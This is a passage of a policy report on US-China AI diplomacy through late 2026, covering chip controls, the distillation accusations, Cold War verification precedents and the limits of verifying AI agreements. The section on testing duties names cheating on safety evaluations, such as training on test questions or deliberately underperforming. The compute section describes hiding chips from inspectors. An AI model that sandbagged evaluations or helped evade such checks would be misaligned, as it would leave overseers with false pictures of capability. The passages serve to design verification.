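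### Chips for safety

Singer uses "chips for safety" to mean a deal in which the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. He says the United States rejected such a deal in 2024 and should reject it again.

Export controls hindered the US-China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted. Beijing protested against American restrictions at the talks, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*.

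MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose trading chips for Chinese restraint on open-weight models, and they think Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. They prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each country adopts safety measures for its own reasons and tells the other about them. Because each country's measures do not depend on what the other does, neither has much to withdraw in a quarrel.

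Parallel action suits model testing, which protects a country whether or not its rival does the same. It is much less suited to slowing a race, because in a stag hunt each state needs some assurance that the other will hold back. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who wants tighter chip controls, would keep chips out of the talks but still negotiate over safety. He wants an agreement that puts some limits on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander think that is currently too much to ask.

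The United States has good reasons to be wary of trading chips for a safety promise. China could drop the promise at any time, but the United States could not take back chips already delivered, and those chips would help China build the powerful systems that the promise was about. The imaginary bargain above also gives China 2 units more than the United States. In Grieco's formula, American satisfaction would be 1 − 2k, where k is how much Washington minds China gaining more. Satisfaction turns negative once k passes 0.5, which is well below the value one would expect between adversaries.

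A president might also be unable to deliver concessions on export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that a House committee advanced several export control bills in April.

The case for trading chip access for Chinese safety rules is still stronger than its critics think. Washington already sells access to chips by taking a share of the revenue from Nvidia's H200 exports to China. A Chinese law requiring tests of open-weight models for weapons misuse would be worth much more to Americans than that money. American leverage is also shrinking as Chinese companies make more of their own chips, so a concession that China would bargain for today may be worth nothing in a few years.

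The two governments could also limit the risk by dealing in instalments. The United States could license one batch of chips each quarter, after China had shown that it tested the models its companies released in the previous quarter. If the testing stopped, the United States would have lost only one batch. Someone would still have to check that the tests were genuine.

The bigger obstacle at present is that China may not concede much in return for looser chip controls. It was slow to take even the H200 chips offered on commercial terms. Trump and Xi did not discuss chip controls at their May 2026 summit, and MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing feeling less need for relief as it pursues self-sufficiency.

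A smaller trade, closer to the fentanyl deal, looks more promising. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Western and Asian governments launched in 2024, left China out. Its members could offer Chinese institutes a place if Chinese developers published safety tests before releasing a model's weights. The United States would give up little, and the members could reverse the decision.

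### The distillation accusations of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, a joint advisory from three American security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies put the number of requests in the millions, called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware. They listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

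China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless the next day and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. Its commerce ministry had already accused many American companies in July of distilling Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

The talks still went ahead on September 20, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed, among other topics, a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). Xi visited the White House four days later.

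Chips were apparently not on the agenda. The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026) quotes Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, calling the most advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and saying that talks about them were "not really happening in these negotiations". Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese opinion piece, says the negotiators also kept the distillation accusations out of the talks, but it seems to infer this from public statements.

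US Commerce Department officials had raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, AsiaOne reports. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. Having a separate forum for this dispute may have made it easier to leave it out of the September talks.

The dispute could still damage cooperation in less visible ways. The three agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, like distillation, involves sending it many difficult questions. If an American company mistook a Chinese laboratory's testing for distillation, the laboratory could get misleading results without knowing it.

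### How strong the separation is

September was a fairly easy test because the agencies' document imposed no penalties and both governments wanted Xi's visit to succeed. Earlier and later disputes better show what cooperation can survive.

| Date | Dispute | Cooperation at stake | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Climate, drug and military talks | China suspended them |
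| February 2023 | Chinese balloon over the United States | Contacts agreed in Bali | The United States postponed a visit, and China cut most contacts for about three months |
| October 2023 | Wider American chip controls | Biden-Xi summit in November | It went ahead, and the two agreed to hold AI talks |
| July 2024 | American arms sales to Taiwan | Nuclear arms talks | China suspended them |
| April 2026 | American accusations of distillation | Trump-Xi summit in May | It went ahead and revived AI talks |
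| September 2026 | Accusations against six named companies | AI talks | They went ahead 12 days later |
| November 2026 | Further American chip restrictions | Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen | It went ahead, and they discussed AI |

Disputes over Taiwan and the balloon stopped cooperation, while it survived disputes over technology. The April case was much like September's. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation came just as Trump was preparing to go to Beijing. Taiwan matters far more to China than American technology restrictions do, and China may have come to expect those restrictions and decided that breaking off talks will not reverse them.

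Seven cases are too few to be sure of this. In all four technology disputes, the presidents were also due to meet soon, and neither side would lightly cancel such a meeting. But a planned meeting does not always protect cooperation. The American secretary of state was days away from visiting Beijing when the balloon appeared.

AI talks that continued through a crisis over Taiwan, with no summit planned, would be much stronger evidence that cooperation can be kept apart from rivalry. Short of that, the two governments could promise to keep the talks going during other disputes. They have already done something like this for trade. Greer said they had agreed to keep certain goods out of any new trade disputes, including American farm products and medical devices and Chinese consumer goods. He did not mention AI talks.

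### Under the trade talks

China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. The Treasury, rather than the State Department, leads on AI for the American side.

Linking the AI talks to trade talks gives them some protection. A government that wants to punish a rival will usually suspend talks that the rival values more than it does. In August 2022 China suspended talks with the United States on military matters, climate, drugs and crime, but not on trade, where it also wanted concessions from Washington. Trade talks also involve senior officials on both sides, who can get a reluctant ministry to act.

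Having trade negotiators handle the AI talks exposes the talks to trade disputes that have nothing to do with AI. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) puts the expiring tariff truce at the top of September's agenda, and reports that Washington was also pressing China over rare-earth magnets. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks could easily collapse too. Because trade negotiators' job is to exchange concessions, they will always be tempted to bring chips into the bargain. They also may not know enough about AI to discuss testing a model.

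For now the trade talks probably protect the AI dialogue more than they endanger it, because both governments want the truce to last. But they have extended it only to January 10, 2027. It would be safer to let technical staff meet on their own schedule, so that they could keep comparing tests while their ministers argued about trade.

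## What can be shared with a rival and what can be checked

If American and Chinese technical staff kept meeting while their ministers argued, they would have to decide what to tell each other. A safety method that one country shares may also make the other's AI more powerful, and neither side will rely on a promise it can't check. The United States and the Soviet Union faced both problems with nuclear weapons.

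### Locks for Soviet bombs

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. It also shared the locks' basic designs with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this was possible. Both countries clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

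The Americans also didn't need to check what the Soviets did with the designs. If the Soviets used them, Americans were safer, and if they didn't, the United States had lost very little. That may be why the United States could share them in the years of the Berlin and Cuban crises, when the two governments hardly trusted each other.

Some AI safety methods could be shared in the same way. Bucknall and colleagues suggest sharing techniques that reliably stop a system from copying or improving itself without human approval. But unlike a lock on a bomb, some safety methods also make the technology more powerful. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful.

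### Measuring each other's explosions

Checking a promise took much longer. In 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each country would monitor the other's tests with seismometers. Thirteen years later the US Senate had still not approved the treaty, partly because Americans disagreed about what the seismometers showed.

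Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the size of its seismic waves, using a formula based on past tests. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. Rock under the Soviet test sites weakens them less, so the formula overestimates Soviet yields unless analysts correct for the difference. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) cites an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska that the formula put at 300 kilotons. The same error would make a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons look like a test of about 560 kilotons.

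Washington wanted to use a method called CORRTEX instead. Engineers bury a cable in a hole about 50 feet from the one holding the bomb, and the spreading shock wave crushes the cable. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, explains that the speed of the crushing gives the bomb's yield. CORRTEX requires a foreign team at the test site, and the Soviets preferred seismometers.

In late 1987 the two governments agreed that each would demonstrate its preferred method at the other's test site, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The Joint Verification Experiment consisted of one nuclear explosion in Nevada in August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. Both teams brought their own instruments to both tests, according to *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, from the Lab-to-Lab archive about American and Russian weapons scientists. The Nevada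 explosion cost $25 million and was carried out only for the experiment. *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the Soviets let the Americans bring a drilling rig to Semipalatinsk and bore their own hole. The treaty came into force in 1990 with new rules for checking compliance.

The scientists in the experiment only had to work out how accurately each method measured an explosion, and neither team had to rely on the other's equipment. It also helped that relations were improving quickly after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the locks of what rivals can do when relations are bad.

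Van der Vink and Paine doubt that measurement was ever the main obstacle. Both countries said throughout that they were keeping to the limit, and the seismic estimates of Soviet tests were consistent with this once analysts allowed for the local rock and normal scatter. Van der Vink and Paine argue that American officials who wanted to keep testing exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for an environmental group that supported such a ban. Still, a government that dislikes a limit on AI could use the same tactic, and better instruments would not change its mind.

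Doubts about verification can also weaken a limit that governments want. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing for nearly three years, from 1958 to 1961, without an agreed way to verify it. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American defence research organisation CNA, lists uncertainty about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing among the pause's problems.

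### Four risks in four kinds of research

Governments have general rules for scientific work with foreigners, such as checking a partner's military links, but few address what is particular to AI. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities. It could help the rival more than the country sharing its knowledge. It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

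They assess these risks in four research areas. Verification methods check claims about an AI system or the computers it runs on, and evaluations test what a model can do. Protocols are written procedures and standards, and infrastructure means shared tools and computing power.

| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Creates openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
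| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is well suited to cooperation between rivals because it usually confirms something the owner has already said. A method for proving how much computing power went into a training run doesn't reveal how to train a better model. Verification can still leak information, since an inspector may notice a data centre's security systems. A rival could also help design a checking tool and hide a weakness in it to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

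Protocols rank safest because they mostly record what both sides already know. For instance, the two countries could agree on how developers should protect model weights from theft without revealing how any particular company does it. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes push standards that favour their own products.

Evaluations of dangerous abilities are riskier because a good tester tries to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products. A rival that learns a new technique like this from a joint test can use it to improve its own models. Tests for weapons skills also contain expert knowledge about weapons. Testing a model for false or biased answers carries much less risk.

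No rating in the table is higher than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against cooperating on evaluations or infrastructure. The ratings are their own judgements, and all 22 authors work at Western institutions. Chinese officials might worry about different secrets, such as what an inspector would learn about their chip supplies. The paper also leaves out how much good each kind of cooperation would do, and protocols could be the safest subject partly because agreeing on them changes little.

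### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for promising subjects in 44 documents they collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards and company reports. Researchers who read both languages went through them line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance approach they discussed. The team then rated how far the two countries agreed on each subject.

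| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous abilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models, including by attacking them; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
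| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; legal liability; trial schemes |

The countries agreed most about ordinary product safety. They shared some concerns about dangerous abilities but framed those concerns differently. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden framed the risk as how much a model would add to what someone building a chemical or biological weapon could already do. A safety test from a Chinese state think tank listed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a 2024 standard but removed the mention from a later draft.

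These findings are now old. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order, which Trump has since revoked. China's later safety frameworks deal with weapons misuse much more directly, so the overlap on that subject has probably grown. Two of the paper's authors rated each overlap separately and settled differences by discussion, which is reasonable, but Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate how often the two agreed, so readers can't tell how many ratings were uncertain.

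Their recommendations partly conflict with the table of risks above. They want the two governments to discuss tests for abilities that matter to national security, and ways to keep those abilities from non-state actors. Bucknall and colleagues consider such tests among the riskier subjects, although Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers. The two positions are compatible if governments discuss how they test without sharing the tests themselves.

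### An exchange on testing for biological misuse

If American and Chinese institutes met to discuss whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, they could begin with the difference in how they frame the risk. A test for illegal content would fail a model that repeats a textbook fact about a toxin, even though anyone could find that fact in a library. The same test might pass a model that corrects a beginner's laboratory mistakes, which could help the beginner a good deal.

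To measure how much a model helps beginners, researchers can give two groups the same harmless laboratory task and let only one group use the model. The institutes could agree on how large such a study needs to be without mentioning a pathogen. Suppose 10 out of 100 people succeed without the model and 15 out of 100 succeed with it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, it would appear by chance in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

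Judged by the four risks, the contents of such an exchange might divide like this:

| Item | Share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which models each side tests, and how long before release | Yes | Reveals no technical knowledge |
| Study design and sample size | Yes | Harmless tasks can illustrate both |
| Definitions of low, medium and high risk | Yes | Each side can apply them with its own tests |
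| General software for running tests | Yes | Britain's Inspect software is already public |
| Results for a named model | In broad terms | Details could tell a criminal which model to choose |
| A way around one model's safeguards | Only with its developer | The developer needs it to fix the problem |
| Questions whose answers would help make a weapon | No | The answers are dangerous, and leaked questions spoil the test |
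| Techniques for getting the most out of a model | No | They could improve the rival's models |

The institutes may eventually be able to test each other's models without revealing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure computing environments that keep test data private. In principle, a Chinese developer could run an American test on an unreleased model without seeing the questions, and the Americans would see the score but not the weights. For now, most of the value would come from the first three rows, because each institute mostly needs to know that the other tests models before release, by a method it respects.

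### People in charge of nuclear launch

Inspectors would need to see different things for different commitments. Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons may be the hardest to check. Inspectors could read written procedures, watch an exercise and confirm that a launch requires action by two officers. They could not expect to examine the software, because no state would show a rival how its nuclear command system works.

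A country could cheat by switching on an automated system after the inspectors had left. It could also follow the wording of an agreement while ignoring its purpose. For example, if an officer has 30 seconds to approve a computer's recommendation and always does, a person is formally in control but not in practice.

Most verification research from 2025 and 2026 concerns advanced chips and data centres, so it helps very little here. Aarne and Petrie include military AI among the possible uses of the chips they propose, but a launch system wouldn't need advanced chips, since the Soviet "dead hand" dates from the 1980s. The commitment therefore depends mainly on each state's interest in keeping control of its own weapons. The two governments could still make cheating harder to excuse by writing down what human control requires, such as a minimum time for the decision and a second source of warning.

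### A duty to test models

A promise to test models before release is easier to check, especially when the developer publishes the weights and outsiders can repeat the tests. The outsiders' results would come too late to withdraw the model, but they could expose a false report and affect how much other governments trust the next one.

A developer could cheat by testing one version of a model and releasing another. To prevent this, the developer could compute a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single number. The developer gives the code to the other side along with the test report, and after release anyone can check that the published weights produce the same code.

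Other kinds of cheating leave less evidence. A developer could train the model on the test questions so that it gives safe answers only to those. It could also put little effort into testing for a dangerous ability, so that the model scores low even if it has the ability. Independent testers with new questions are the best protection against both.

Closed models are harder to check than open-weight ones. Bucknall and colleagues describe research on "verifiable audits", in which a developer proves that a reported result is accurate, in some designs without revealing the weights. They say that methods for proving mathematically that a language model will behave safely are severely underdeveloped. If a testing rule applied equally to both countries, compliance would therefore be easier to check for China's open-weight developers than for the leading American ones, and Beijing could reasonably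 ask that American companies admit outside auditors.

### A limit on large training runs

Proposals to limit the most powerful AI often cap the amount of computing used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement of such a cap into three parts: watching the chips in known data centres, tracking new chips so that they go only to those data centres, and finding hidden chips.

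Inspectors already have practical ways to watch known data centres. They can install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and ask the owner to rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. If they are still unsure, the owner can cut the power. Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies make the essential parts. AI chips depend on ASML's lithography machines and on fast memory that only three companies make. China's growing chip industry complicates this, since inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

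Verification is weakest at finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten measure data centres in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks far too large for the building. In one study, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's, and a facility with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container.

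Whether small sites matter depends on the training limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training that uses more than a set total number of calculations, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ depending on the proposal. The next table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three of these limits, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed.

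| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

Governments could probably check a limit of 10²⁷ operations with satellites and ordinary intelligence, because breaking it within a year would take roughly 80,000 chips. They would have little chance of enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ that way, because the roughly 2,000 chips behind DeepSeek's V3 would draw only around 2 megawatts, well below what the satellite study could detect. Better algorithms also let developers get the same abilities from less computing, so a limit that is easy to check today would have to fall over time to prevent the same abilities.

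These figures assume nobody is trying to hide. A cheat could hide chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity or spread them across several buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a hidden site of 100,000 chips can't be ruled out completely, though hiding one would be difficult. Of about 20 million advanced AI chips in the world, researchers have traced nearly 16 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unexplained, enough for ten such sites. Their paper doesn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which an agreement between them would depend on most.

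Chips that report their own use are still a proposal. They would reduce the need for inspectors, but each country would fear that the other had tampered with them. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. In one of their solutions, every AI chip would carry two security processors, one from each bloc, and would lock itself if their outputs differed. This resembles the 1988 experiment, in which each side brought its own instruments. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100.

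*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) examines how to check limits on research, because better algorithms could undermine a limit on training runs. It lists 28 possible methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but says some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Some promising experiments need few chips, so inspectors would have to rely largely on people reporting their colleagues, which is a lot to expect in either country.

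Verification of AI is a young field, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) points out. The paper is about how to record the data that enter and leave a group of AI computers when neither side trusts the other's chips. Scientists from China and the West have already discussed verification at an unofficial dialogue, and the two governments could go further by repeating the 1988 experiment with computers. Each would train a harmless model at home and keep its exact size secret, while a visiting team used electricity use and network traffic to estimate the amount of computing. The two sides would then compare the estimates with the true figures to learn how accurate the methods are before deciding whether they wanted a limit.

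## What the official US-China talks on AI have produced

The US and Chinese governments are far from inspecting each other's AI. Between November 2023 and early December 2026, American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at at least five meetings, but their officials are known to have held only two sessions of a formal dialogue on it, in Geneva and New York.

### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi met in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. According to the White House's summary, they "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems". The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and noted that neither side had made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

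Officials met in Geneva six months later, on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the White House's National Security Council, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies supported him, according to Geopolitechs.

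The Americans wanted to discuss safety and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to export controls and said the United Nations should lead on global rules, which the Americans did not endorse. Afterwards each government published its own summary, and the talks produced no joint statement, shared project or new rule.

### Why Geneva led nowhere

Most accounts blame the choice of delegates, since American technical officials met Chinese diplomats who wanted export controls on chips lifted. Geopolitechs argues that the diplomats saw AI much as they had seen climate, as a way to steady the broader relationship with the United States. On that view, it made sense for them to raise the controls, China's biggest complaint about American AI policy, but the Americans had not come to negotiate over them.

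Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 study, blames both delegations. It argues that the channel collapsed when Trump took office mainly because it was staffed by generalists from diplomacy and the National Security Council rather than by institutions with technical skill and authority over frontier models. This is more compatible with the usual account than it seems, because although Chhabra and Center knew the technology better than the diplomats opposite them, neither ran a testing laboratory or could order a company to change a model.

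The talks probably ended more because of politics than because of staffing. Later in 2024 the two governments agreed to hold a second round, but they had not held it when Biden left office in January 2025. The new administration showed little interest in one.

### One sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in November 2024, at a summit of Pacific economies in Lima. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. In mid-2026, Asia Society still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

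The Lima statement does not define human control, but it commits both governments to keeping it over one specific decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. A government that let a computer make that decision would plainly be breaking its word.

Almost no further cooperation followed. Neither the Geneva channel nor Center's post continued after the change of administration, and Washington's dealings with Beijing on AI were mostly about chips. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* attributes the lack of cooperation partly to China's determination to narrow the American lead.

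### What Mythos changed in Washington

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about five weeks before Trump went to Beijing. In a television interview around the time of the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the model a "step function jump" (a sudden rise in power) and said he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He said the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors. He also described China as substantially behind, so he was presenting the talks as low-risk for the United States.

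The talks' clearest effects were on US domestic policy. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order under which security agencies would work with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking skills. A model that did well enough would count as a "covered frontier model". According to Asia Society, the order encourages developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release. Companies can refuse, but asking for early access to the most powerful American models was still a shift for an administration that had promised a year earlier to win the AI race.

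The evidence that Mythos restarted diplomacy with China is weaker, consisting mainly of the timing and Bessent's remark. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that specialists had spent months predicting what the visit would achieve, so the presidents would have met anyway. Mythos may help explain why they discussed AI safety when they did.

Trump sounded less sure than Bessent. He told Fox News that it was hard to propose guardrails "when we are competing with each other", but added a moment later that he wanted some.

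### Beijing, May 2026

On May 17, the White House published a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which called the trip the first by an American president since 2017 and presented it as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. The public learned about the AI dialogue from Beijing two days later. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told a reporter at a press briefing that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

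The US government issued no matching announcement, though Bessent had already said much the same on television. Neither government named a delegation or a date. Asia Society took the lack of a US announcement as an early sign that the two bureaucracies were not equally ready.

In the following weeks, the trade negotiators took charge of the AI talks. Fudan University's commentary on the summit called this a practical choice because the trade teams met often and had a stable channel of communication. It predicted that the talks would tend to focus on export controls and the governance of AI models.

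### New York, September 2026

In July, Reuters reported that the US and China would meet before Xi's visit to Washington in September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. Asia Times expected frontier model risks and intellectual property protection to top the agenda for Xi's visit.

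The session took place in New York as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Published accounts connect only Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng with the AI discussion. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's proposals are less clear. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests that week, but Greer, the US trade representative, said chips were barely being discussed. Both accounts can be true if China asked for looser controls and the Americans declined to negotiate.

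China's official description of the talks was brief. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges as a whole "candid, in-depth and constructive", nearly the same words Beijing had used about the Geneva talks.

Trump's public statements that week were hard to reconcile with his Treasury secretary's proposal for a formal line to Beijing. On September 22 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which did not contradict the proposal. But two days later, a few hours before he stood beside Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", which did. He added that China agreed and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Xi then said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

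### Two versions of the Washington agreement

Xi's state visit ended on Friday, September 25. The White House published its list of results late that night, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the three sentences on AI from each list. The two versions differ in only a few words.

| Subject | White House | State Council |
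|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

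The sentences match so closely that officials must have negotiated them. That makes them better evidence of agreement than the Geneva summaries, in which each government mostly described its own concerns.

The American and Chinese accounts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so both accounts refer to the same technology, including today's models.

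The difference in dates matters a little more, because a session in October would have fitted the American version but not the Chinese one. A session in December would fit neither. Both versions refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the two governments counted New York as the first.

Neither version commits either country to test a model, hold back a release or limit anything, and neither names the officials who will attend or the agencies that will run the channel. Separately, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If that work succeeds, it could do more than the AI dialogue to stop a faulty warning from causing a war.

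### Three accounts of Shenzhen

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command. This was the most detailed agenda either government had made public. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, was to advance this work.

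Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, at that year's APEC summit. Three people who were there gave different accounts of what the two leaders had agreed about AI.

Trump said the United States and China needed joint guardrails on AI but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that he and Xi discussed superintelligence with strong interest but did not go into what it meant. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published the same day, reports that he rejected global regulation, so his guardrails were evidently meant only for the two countries.

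Xi said that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The article presents this as Xi's view, but reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship.

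The strongest claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC on November 20, after returning to Washington, that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work.

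Bessent also described the commitment inconsistently. He first said people should be involved in any military decision, then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Some warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. The first version would forbid this, while the second would allow it and would also allow a drone to pick its own target in a small raid. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, since someone who only watches a screen could be said to be involved.

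If Xi did agree to what Bessent described, the agreement would extend the Lima principle well beyond nuclear weapons. But a finance minister's television interview is a poor basis for a military rule, because officers in either country would need to know which weapons the rule covers, and neither government has explained that.

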